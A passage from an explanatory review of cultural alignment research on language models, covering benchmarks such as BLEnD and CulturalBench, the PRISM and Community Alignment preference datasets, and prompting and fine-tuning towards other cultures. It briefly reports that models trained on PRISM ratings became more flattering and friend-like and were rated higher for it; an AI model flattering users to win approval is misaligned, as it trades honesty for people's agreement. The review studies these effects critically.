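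The multiple-choice results are consistent with that suspicion. GUIR, the winning team in this format, scored 97.47% over 30 places but 94.81% over the 14 new ones. If every place counts equally, it must have scored about 99.8% on the 16 older ones. The older questions could be easier, but either way, a score so close to perfect leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

The new data leaves a little more room for improvement. GPT-4.1 scored 92.69% on multiple choice and Qwen3 scored 89.59%. GUIR's winning system had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reason through each question, then used voting and a debate between several copies of a model to correct mistakes. It scored about two points higher than GPT-4.1's plain answers. Multiple-choice questions still identify weak systems, the worst of which scored far below 80%, but they hardly distinguish the best ones.

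The short-answer results are more puzzling. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5%. The leading team also averaged 59.5%, using a newer model, GPT-5.2-chat, with passages about local culture retrieved from a knowledge base. If models lost points mainly because they lacked knowledge, a newer model with reference material should have done better. Perhaps the knowledge base didn't contain the right facts, or perhaps both systems were close to the highest score achievable when answers are strictly matched against those of five people.

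The format still separates models lower in the ranking, where Qwen3 averaged 52%. It also shows large differences between models in individual languages. A system of several models that debated the answer averaged only 55.1%, but it scored 79.2% in Singaporean Tamil and 54.8% in Irish, about 14 points above GPT-4.1 in each. These language scores are more useful than the average to a developer who wants to serve Irish or Tamil speakers.

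### Questions written to defeat a model

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released CulturalBench in 2024 and revised it in 2025. They borrowed from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A person starts from something they know or have observed in their own culture, and an AI tool helps them turn it into a question. A second model then tries to answer, so the writer can see whether the question is hard enough.

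The team then removes questions that aren't about culture and corrects the grammar. Five people from the culture mark every answer they consider possible, and the team keeps a question only if at least four agree. The revised benchmark has 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions, with topics from food to greetings.

Requiring four votes out of five gives a cleaner answer key than BLEnD's, but it excludes customs on which local people differ. If the human score of 92.4% comes from the same five people whose votes decided which questions to keep, the rule also guaranteed a score of at least 80%.

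Red-teaming also affects the models' scores. Because the writers looked for questions that models get wrong, a low score doesn't measure how much everyday knowledge a model lacks. The questions may also put the model the writers were trying to beat at an unfair disadvantage to models they didn't use.

### From one choice to four judgments

CulturalBench has two versions with the same questions. In the Easy version, the model picks one of four options. In the Hard version, it judges each option separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgments are right.

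An invented item might ask how a dinner guest in Egypt should show satisfaction with the meal. The options are to leave a little food, finish everything, ask for the recipe, or stack the plates. If a model considers the first option 90% likely to be right and the second 70% likely, it gets the point in the Easy version by picking the first, but gets nothing in the Hard version because it calls both true. The Hard version therefore also tests whether the model can rule out a custom that is polite in many other countries.

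Guessing is much less effective in the Hard version. A random choice among four options is right 1 time in 4, but random true-or-false answers for four options are all right only (1/2)⁴ of the time, or 1 in 16. Answering "true" a quarter of the time raises the chance to 1/4 × (3/4)³, or 10.5%, which is the best that guessing at a fixed rate can do on an item with one true option. A model that always answered "false" would judge three of the four options correctly and still score zero.

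GPT-4o scored highest on the Hard version, at 61.5%, and the weakest model scored 28.7%. In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4o scored 27.3 points lower on Hard than on Easy. The scoring rule makes such gaps look large because a model must get all four judgments right to earn credit for a question. If the judgments were independent and equally accurate, a score of 61.5% would require 88.6% accuracy on each (0.886⁴ ≈ 0.615), and a score of 28.7% would require 73.2%. The 33-point difference between the best and weakest models would then correspond to about 15 points per judgment.

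On CulturalBench, models did worst on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East. GPT-4o beat the French company Mistral's model on European questions and DeepSeek's on Chinese ones, so a model developed in a region did not necessarily know more about it than a foreign model. The South American result contrasts with GPT-4.1's 99.2% on BLEnD's multiple-choice questions about Ecuador. This may be partly because the two tests used different models, but BLEnD's wrong options are also probably easier to reject, since they are answers from other places, while people wrote CulturalBench's to mislead a model.

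CulturalBench separated models well when the paper came out, because their scores varied widely. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score doesn't show how far apart today's best models are. On the Hard version, GPT-4o scored about 31 points below humans, which left more room for improvement than BLEnD's multiple-choice format does now.

### Knowing how people live and sharing their values

BLEnD and CulturalBench test what a model knows about everyday life in a culture, so a high score does not show that the model's values have become less Western. Sukiennik and colleagues nonetheless describe BLEnD as the work most similar to their own study of values. No study seems to have tested whether models that score higher on either benchmark for a country also come closer to that country's values.

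The most closely related evidence suggests that a model can have information about a culture without using it by default. In Tao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o came close to Jordan's position on the cultural map when told to answer as a Jordanian, but not without that instruction.

GPT-4.1's results also suggest that a model's values don't closely follow its cultural knowledge. In English, it correctly answered 58.2% of the short questions about Egypt and 59.0% of those about Sweden, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet the earlier GPT models on Tao and colleagues' map were all much closer to countries such as Sweden than to the group that includes Egypt. If values followed knowledge closely, one would expect a model with values similar to Sweden's to know Sweden noticeably better than Egypt. The comparison is rough because it involves different models, and the two countries'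 questions may not be equally difficult.

BLEnD's questions also avoid many of the subjects on which WEIRD and other populations disagree. The instructions for question writers list "Who usually does the house chores in [region X]?" as an example of a stereotypical question to leave out. This is a sensible precaution, but a question about chores is more closely related to beliefs about men, women and duty than a question about snacks is.

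In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate knowledge from values. They collected value judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They dropped questions that facts or rules could settle and kept those in which values or social norms determine the central judgment. Most BLEnD questions would probably be dropped under these criteria, since they are about what people do rather than what they should do.

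Even knowing a population's general values may not be enough. The participants filled in value questionnaires and said which values mattered most in specific situations, such as a family problem. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. Yao and colleagues add that people can reach the same answer from different values. For example, a model may correctly state that employees in Seoul often attend dinners after work but fail to identify whether a given employee goes out of loyalty, ambition or fear of the boss.

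A simple correlation between knowledge and value scores would be hard to interpret. Rich countries tend to have more text online, which helps models learn about life there, and models' values also tend to be closer to those of rich countries. The two scores could therefore rise together without either affecting the other.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* measures values by comparing the share of people in favour of each topic with the share of a model's responses in favour. The human shares correlated at 0.7 to 0.95 between most pairs of countries in the study, so a model with one fixed set of opinions could match several countries fairly well while knowing little about any of them. A more informative test would be to teach a model many facts about daily life in Ethiopia and then check whether its judgments of divorce or of duties to parents had moved towards Ethiopian opinion.

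## PRISM and Community Alignment: human feedback from many countries

PRISM records which chatbot answers particular people preferred, so a developer could use it to train a model. Unlike benchmarks such as BLEnD and NormAd, it has no answer key for grading models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) because existing feedback datasets came mostly from small or narrow groups and included little information about the raters.

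### A survey and six conversations

In late 2023, PRISM recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In an initial survey, each person wrote a short "constitution" describing how an AI model should always behave, along with a few sentences about their own values. They also reported their age, gender, religion, ethnicity, education and country, and used sliders to rate how important various qualities were in a model. Most wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and the average ratings for these qualities were 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which received an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

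Most participants then held six conversations in English. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to them, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The best-rated model continued the conversation, giving two alternative answers to rate at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to its rater's profile.

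Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is still skewed towards White, Western and educated people and includes only English speakers. Britain and the United States supply 40% of the raters, with 300 people each, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Raters from outside the West speak English and do paid work online, so they may differ a good deal from their compatriots in the World Values Survey.

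To train on PRISM, researchers usually turn the ratings into pairs. If one person rates four answers 80, 60, 55 and 20, there are six pairs, each with a preferred answer. *P-GenRM* (2026), which describes a method for personal reward models, drops pairs that differ in quality by less than 10%, which would remove the pair rated 60 and 55. Not every pair has to do with values. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), someone asks who the president of South Africa is and prefers GPT-4's "Cyril Ramaphosa" to another model's "Jacob Zuma". Training on that pair would teach a model accuracy, regardless of where the rater was born.

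### Who raises which topics

In the first of three case studies using PRISM, Kirk and colleagues grouped 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how each topic's popularity varied with participants' backgrounds. About 11% of the estimated differences were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ identity more than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

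Participants' preferences also varied within groups of people who asked nearly identical questions. One such group, of seven religious and seven irreligious participants, asked whether God exists. Differences in what people talk about therefore can't fully explain differences in their ratings.

### How the ranking of models depends on the raters

In the next case study, the team ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people. The method resembles Google's PageRank. An imaginary walker moves from model to model and is more likely to move to one that people rated higher than the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run.

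The ranking changed with the raters and the type of conversation:

| Model | Raters or conversations | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Participants in Africa | Up 7 places |
| Llama-7B | Participants in Asia | Down 7 places |
| PaLM 2 | Participants in the United States | Down 4 places |

Zephyr-7B did well on controversial topics but badly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

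Some of the regional changes in rank may be noise. When the team repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, almost any of the ten best models could rank first. A region's participants are also a limited sample, so a shift of several places doesn't show that Africans like something particular about Mistral-7B.

The ratings also reflect style. Longer answers and those ending in a question scored higher. Refusals scored lower, as did answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though by less. These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, but a model trained on the ratings could learn these style preferences along with any cultural ones.

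### When one group chooses for everyone

In the last case study, the team tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everybody. They drew small groups of Americans, picked the model each group rated highest, and measured how well it suited other Americans. They did the same with Britons.

Small groups were more likely than large ones to choose models badly. Groups of 100 drawn from a single category, such as men, tended to choose models that suited people outside that category less well. Averages can hide this effect. For example, groups of 100 White Americans seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left non-White Americans worse off.

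In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model. Since people disagreed this much within one country, a separate chatbot for each country wouldn't satisfy everyone.

The experiment used ratings to choose among existing models and didn't train any. It shows that the choice of raters matters when a company decides which version of a model to release, but it doesn't show how much a model would change if it were trained on different people's feedback.

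### Answers that vary less than people's preferences

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) pointed out a different limitation of preference data, which is that raters can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer secular advice. If every model gives secular advice, the data won't show the preference for faith-based replies, however many religious raters take part.

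A simple reward model makes the problem clear. Suppose an answer's score is

r = w·t + s,

where t is how religious the answer is, w is how much the rater likes that, and s covers everything else. The probability that the rater prefers A to B depends on

r(A) − r(B) = w·(t_A − t_B) + s_A − s_B.

If both answers are equally religious, t_A − t_B is zero, so any value of w fits the data equally well.

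The team, mostly at Meta, tested how similar models' answers are by surveying 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, in their own language (in India, Hindi or English). For each request, they chose among four answers. Two represented opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

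Most requests concerned one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Zhang and colleagues scored a traditional or survival-oriented choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expressive one as 1. They then used GPT-4o to score 21 models' answers to the same requests.

Almost all the models' English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. Some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

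The 41% figure probably exaggerates the gap because people's scores are noisy. The main analysis left out every choice of Llama's standard answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. A typical participant saw about 14 requests on the two axes, so an American's score on each axis is based on about three choices. Someone who picked three of the remaining answers at random would miss the exact midpoint about three times in four. Some of the spread between people is therefore due to chance, whereas each model's score is an average over all relevant requests.

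Many people also seem to like the standard answer, perhaps because it sounds more natural than answers written to represent a value. But Indians chose it only 35% of the time, so it suited them less than it suited Americans.

People's scores varied widely within each country but were distributed similarly in all five. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests weren't political. The differences over God and abortion that separate countries on the map may have little bearing on what people want from a wedding toast. A model's position on the map is therefore a poor guide to how well it suits a country's users in everyday tasks.

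### Asking one model for different answers

Developers usually collect candidate answers by giving a model the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Across the 21 models, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival-oriented one.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt named neither value.

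When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's ordinary answers were four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" The new method produced one answer that suggested working on the task for five minutes and another that said life isn't all about productivity.

The team then tested whether more varied answers make values easier to learn. They paired the opening messages from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o labelled the answer in each set that best matched a chosen value, and the researchers trained Llama models on these labels. The table shows how often, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, GPT-4o judged the trained 8-billion-parameter model's answer closer to the chosen value than the original model's. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

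| Value to learn | Ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Four training methods, two model sizes and four values made 32 such comparisons. Deliberately different answers gave the best result in 31 of them. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by putting examples in its prompt, where PRISM's answers worked better.

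Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods can't learn these values from PRISM. That is too strong, since PRISM's answers produced a clear shift towards survival values and self-expression. The experiment does show that PRISM's answers give models little opportunity to learn some values. But GPT-4o chose every preferred answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much models could learn from the ratings of PRISM's participants. GPT-4o also judged the models' answers, so a model could win by learning GPT-4o's idea of "traditional".

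### What Community Alignment contains

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, which they describe as the largest open multilingual preference dataset. Its raters are a separate group from the 15,000 people in the survey but live in the same five countries. They wrote in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, living in 5 countries |
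| Sets of answers judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Source of the answers | 21 models | Llama 3.3 70B |
| What raters did | Rated every answer from 1 to 100 | Chose a favourite of four |

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which uses both datasets, notes that PRISM's ratings show how strongly someone preferred one answer, while Community Alignment records only a favourite, without ranking the other three answers. Choosing a favourite yields three pairs to compare, instead of the six from rating all four answers. But Community Alignment does let researchers see how much people disagree about the same answers, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Its raters also explained 44% of their choices.

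Community Alignment covers far fewer countries than PRISM, three of them rich and Western, and none in Africa or the Middle East. Its raters also needed some English to read the instructions and write their explanations. About 82% of the Indian raters had completed a post-secondary qualification or begun a graduate degree, and 69% were men. Zhang and colleagues released subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance them by education. The Hindi speakers the dataset adds are mostly highly educated, and Henrich's review found that education can affect moral reasoning even within a country.

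### Learning one person's preferences

Researchers have used PRISM mainly to fit models to individuals. It suits this work because it is the only public dataset with lasting user IDs, user profiles, numerical ratings and several answers to each prompt, according to *PEARL* (2026), a study of preferences that change over time. Chatbot Arena, a much larger collection of public votes between pairs of models, doesn't track voters across conversations.

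But PRISM has little data on each person. *Drift* (2025), which adjusts a model to a user while the model writes, says that at most 50 examples per person are too few to build a reliable reward model for each user. *EXACT* (2026) reports that separate reward models for ten PRISM users, with about 20 pairs each, predicted the preferred answer 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

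Newer methods therefore share information between people. *LoRe* (2025) learns a few common reward functions and represents each person as a mixture of them:

r_person(answer) = w₁r₁(answer) + w₂r₂(answer) + … + w_k r_k(answer).

The method learns the shared functions r₁ to r_k from everyone's ratings, so a new user's few ratings only have to set that user's weights. It outperformed the other methods tested on 643 PRISM users whose data it hadn't trained on, using fewer than four examples per person on average. It assumes that people differ in a limited number of ways, and a preference held by only a few raters may not get its own function.

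Another obstacle is that PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same answers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) addressed this with ratings from language models playing different users, 50 for each prompt. Results from such data partly reflect how well a model imitates people.

Community Alignment has enough data per person to avoid some of these problems, but researchers don't always use its other strengths. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each, about ten times as many pairs per user as in PRISM. But it kept only the English data, which left out about two thirds of the dataset.

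### Models trained on PRISM, judged by the people in it

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people like the resulting models. In 2025, the researchers brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, to compare four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and another was a Llama model with information about the user in its prompt.

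The team trained the other two from Llama 3.1 8B. For one, they pooled everybody's PRISM preferences and used DPO, which makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]).

A is the preferred answer and B is the other one. π is the probability that the new model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as A gains probability relative to B, and β controls how far the new model can move from the original.

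For the personalized model, the team also learned ten extra inputs for each user, which the model reads before the prompt. They work like words but are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The loss becomes

α·L(this user) + (1 − α)·L(generic user),

so the model learns both the person's preferences and the group's. An earlier paper, *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), introduced the method and found that it worked best on PRISM when users shared a set of preference clusters.

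| Model | Chosen as best opening answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – |
| User information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Tailoring the model to each person added only 1.5 points out of 100. Training on people who want contradictory things did not make the model worse for each of them, although Kirk and colleagues had thought it might.

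This doesn't show that the models became less Western. The trained models wrote longer opening answers, 355 characters on average versus 306 for ordinary Llama, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. When the team adjusted for length, the personalized model kept an advantage, but the pooled model's advantage shrank much more. The trained models were also more flattering and acted more like a friend, and people rated them higher for it. People in many countries may like long, agreeable answers, so a model could please all of them without learning anything about their cultures.

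The experiment also casts doubt on simulated raters. When GPT-4o read a real participant's four conversations and profile, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time. The participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69% of the time, and chance would give 25%. When GPT-4o held its own conversations as a participant, it tended to raise subjects such as remote work, while real people also raised abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Simulated ratings are therefore likely to be least informative about the moral subjects on which people disagree most.

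### Training on different groups of raters

Other data provide direct evidence that raters' backgrounds affect a trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. Models trained on women's feedback produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, a difference of 0.035 (p = 0.002) that was consistent across seven kinds of model. But training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly affect the models' emotional awareness.

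Raters thus seem to influence a model only on the subjects they rated, which fits Ryan and colleagues' findings on the chatbot Starling. PRISM's participants chose their own subjects, and Americans raised abortion most often, so a model trained on PRISM would learn about it disproportionately from American ratings.

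## Prompting and fine-tuning models towards other cultures

Collecting new ratings from thousands of people, as PRISM and Community Alignment did, is expensive. It is cheaper to steer a model with existing survey answers, through its prompt or by fine-tuning. Several attempts to do this have improved the score they targeted, but it is much less clear that they change the advice a model gives.

### Software that writes the prompt

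Tao and colleagues wrote their cultural prompts by hand. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, had software search for better ones. They used the same ten questions and the same map, with five open-weight models. A second language model proposes wordings for the instruction, and the software measures how well the first model imitates a set of training countries under each wording. It keeps the instruction θ with the lowest average distance:

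θ* = argmin_θ (1/|C|) Σ d(c, θ).

C is the set of training countries, and d(c, θ) is the distance on the map between the model's answers for country c and the country's real position. The team used 80% of the countries for the search and tested the result on the other 20%, repeating this five times so that each country was in the test group once.

The researchers tried two search methods, each once with a small model proposing the prompt wordings and once with a large one, for a total of four set-ups. The hand-written prompt was "You are a citizen of X."

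| Average distance | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Best optimized set-up | Worst optimized set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 1.84 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 | 2.02 |

One of the four optimization set-ups beat the hand-written prompt on four of the five models, but all four did worse than it on Llama 3.3. Overall, 12 of the 20 optimized results were worse than the hand-written prompt, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. The gains also depended heavily on the country. Compared with its default answers, GPT-OSS 120B's best prompt moved it 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 units closer to the United States.

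The test used countries that were new to the software but the same ten questions. An instruction that only discouraged extreme answers could bring a model closer to most countries without drawing on any knowledge of them. Wording alone can have large effects on this map, as Nguyen and Ahmad found when they changed the tone of the questions. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance doesn't necessarily mean more appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing or longer conversations, neither of which they tested.

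### CultureLLM: fifty questions for nine cultures

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so users don't have to find the right prompt. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) built a training set from only 50 WVS questions, on topics such as religion, migration and ethics. It defined nine cultures by language and used the average answer from one or two countries for each. Jordan and Iraq represented Arabic culture, for example, and Mexico and Argentina represented Spanish.

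Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so the team multiplied them in three steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites each question in different sentence structures. A filter compares the meaning of each version with the original, and the team keeps five.
2. Software replaces some of the words in each version with synonyms from GPT-4, producing two new questions per version.
3. Every new question keeps the survey answer to the original.

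This gives 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 extra examples per culture. The English model learns to answer "disagree" when asked whether men make better political leaders than women, while the Arabic model learns to answer "strongly agree".

The reworded survey questions don't always keep the original meaning. One item is about making one's parents proud, but a published variant refers to bringing "vanity" to them. Li and colleagues report, however, that 50 people judged the generated questions equivalent in meaning overall.

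The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for each culture, at a cost of about $6 per model, and also trained one model on all nine. They tested the models on 59 collections of texts in the nine languages, rather than on the WVS. In these tests, a model has to detect things such as hate speech, offensive language or spam. The fine-tuned models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average. This is a stricter test than asking more survey questions, because the training data contained no such tasks. But detecting spam has little to do with values, and only 65 of the 68,672 test items asked for open-ended text, so the result provides almost no evidence about how the models give advice.

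All the training questions were in English, which Li and colleagues found could work better than training on translations. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a similar result by Jinnai, in which English data reflecting Japanese moral norms produced a better match than Japanese data reflecting Western norms. Both results suggest that the content of the examples matters more than their language.

### Did the models learn culture or the task?

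*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CultureLLM procedure with newer open models and added Greek, for ten cultures in total. For each culture, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. They then tested the adapters on much the same detection tasks as CultureLLM.

After training, the average F1 score rose from 23.8 to 27.2 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It fell from 30.0 to 28.0 for the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use. Both versions gave fewer unusable replies. The base model's share of these fell from 20.1% to 14.7%, so at least part of its improvement may come from following instructions better.

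The team also tested every adapter on every culture's texts. If the Korean adapter had learned something specifically Korean, it should do better on Korean texts than the Turkish or German adapter. They summarized the results in a distinctiveness score,

D = (1/n) Σᵢ [Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ],

where Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of culture j's adapter on culture i's texts. A score of 1 means that no adapter beat the matching one on any culture's texts. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76, so the matching adapter was on average 24% below the best one. For many cultures, then, another culture's survey answers were more useful training data than their own.

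Low scores are more informative than high ones, because if all ten adapters behaved identically, every ratio would be 1, and so would D. Qwen 2.5's score of 0.92 could therefore mean that its adapters learned their own cultures well or that they hardly differed from one another.

Adilazuarda and colleagues then added NormAd's stories to the survey data, reasoning that people's stated values often differ from their behaviour. For the instruction-tuned Llama, distinctiveness rose from 0.76 to 0.89, and the F1 score was about 11 points higher than with survey data alone. But Gemma 2's F1 score rose by less than a point and Qwen's fell slightly, so adding stories about local norms isn't a reliable remedy either.

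### Training on the worst-matched groups

In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele tried a more targeted approach. They tested 63 types of Americans, Chinese and Poles on a single WVS question, how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. Slovaks stood in for the Poles because the survey's seventh wave has no Polish data. The scores below are Wasserstein distances, scaled from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (answers at opposite ends of the scale).

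They fine-tuned two of the models on the five types each had imitated worst. For the Polish model Bielik, all five were American, and for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B, all five were Chinese. The training examples were about 1,000 to 1,200 WVS questions and answers on subjects other than religion, with each group's most common response treated as correct. The test used the same survey but a different subject.

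Bielik's average distance for its five targets fell by 16.8%, with a decrease for every target. Qwen's rose by 13.9%, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen was too small or that its earlier preference tuning made it harder to change, but they can't distinguish between these explanations from their experiment.

Bielik's success looks less impressive when the other groups are included. The country averages after training below are calculated from the published changes.

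| Bielik's average distance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five American targets | 0.342 | 0.284 |
| All 17 American types | 0.288 | 0.277 |
| All 23 Slovak types | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| All 23 Chinese types | 0.173 | 0.250 |

After training, Bielik matched the Americans who weren't targets slightly worse on average, but it matched the Slovaks, who weren't in the training data, better. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned transferable patterns in how particular groups of Americans answer. A simpler explanation, which they also discuss, is that training pushed all its answers towards "very important". That would bring Bielik closer to religious Americans and moderately religious Slovaks, and further from the Chinese, 52% of whom chose 1. Averaged over all 63 types, Bielik ended up slightly further from people's answers than before, and the five types it matched worst were now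 all older Chinese people.

A developer who checked only the five targets would have counted this as a success. The experiment used one test question and no free text, so it can't show whether Bielik's advice to Americans or Chinese people changed.

### Re3Culture: asking people about particular situations

These results may be modest partly because survey answers are poor training targets. Yao and colleagues built Re3Culture, their dataset of more than 6,000 questions from four Asian countries, to provide richer ones. Participants chose realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive in their own culture. For each question, they ranked the values that should guide the answer, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid.

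Participants did this from two perspectives, their own and the one they believed their community expected. The two were similar but not the same. When models imitated members of a culture, their answers were generally closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. Training a model on such imitations would risk teaching it what people think their community expects instead of what they value themselves.

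Yao and colleagues also found that questionnaires only weakly predict which values people prioritize in particular situations. When participants ranked one value above another for a question, their questionnaires gave the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the four cultures, people put conformity ahead of self-direction on questions about law and justice, but put self-direction well ahead on questions about their own life choices. A model trained to treat a whole country as "conformist" would get the questions about life choices wrong.

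Ordinary preference ratings had a different weakness, which was that participants seldom cited values as a reason for them. The team classified the reasons PRISM's participants gave for their ratings in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Asking participants to rank their values explicitly avoids this problem. A language model judged that 95.3% of participants' written answers fitted their rankings, compared with 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values.

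Re3Culture probably makes its four cultures look more different than they are in daily life, because language models first filtered out questions on which they predicted cultures would agree, and participants then picked those they found distinctive. Even so, differences between demographic groups within a culture were nearly as large as those between cultures (0.306 against 0.354 on the same measure). The experiments concern what a model should aim for and do not show whether training on the data would improve its advice.

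### Whether less WEIRD is better

All these methods assume that a closer match with local opinion is an improvement. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) questioned that assumption in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* by checking five models' WVS answers against human-rights charters. They ranked countries by how closely each model matched them, and correlated this ranking with five other country rankings, one for each letter of WEIRD. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or three regional charters.

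| Model | Average correlation with the WEIRD rankings | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

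Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. In percentage points, this is true only when they are compared with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was at least as WEIRD as GPT-4 but had almost the same violation rate as Qwen, and BLOOM had a lower rate than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. Under the Universal Declaration, the average rate was 13.5% for the three more WEIRD models and 14.8% for the other two. With only five models, which differ in many other ways, a gap of 1.3 points is very weak evidence of a trade-off between being less WEIRD and respecting human rights.

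Some of the violations are also doubtful. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although the answer describes an abuse without approving of it. Other cases are clearer, but they don't show a simple split between the models. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM both agreed that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is. Llama 3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man.

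The concern doesn't depend on these five models. In the WVS, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. A model trained to reproduce Tajik answers would learn to say that it is sometimes justified.

### Describing a view without adopting it

A developer can avoid this outcome without going back to Western defaults, because the model doesn't have to adopt the majority view in a survey as its own. It can accurately tell a researcher how people in Tajikistan answered and still tell a woman there that her husband has no right to hit her.

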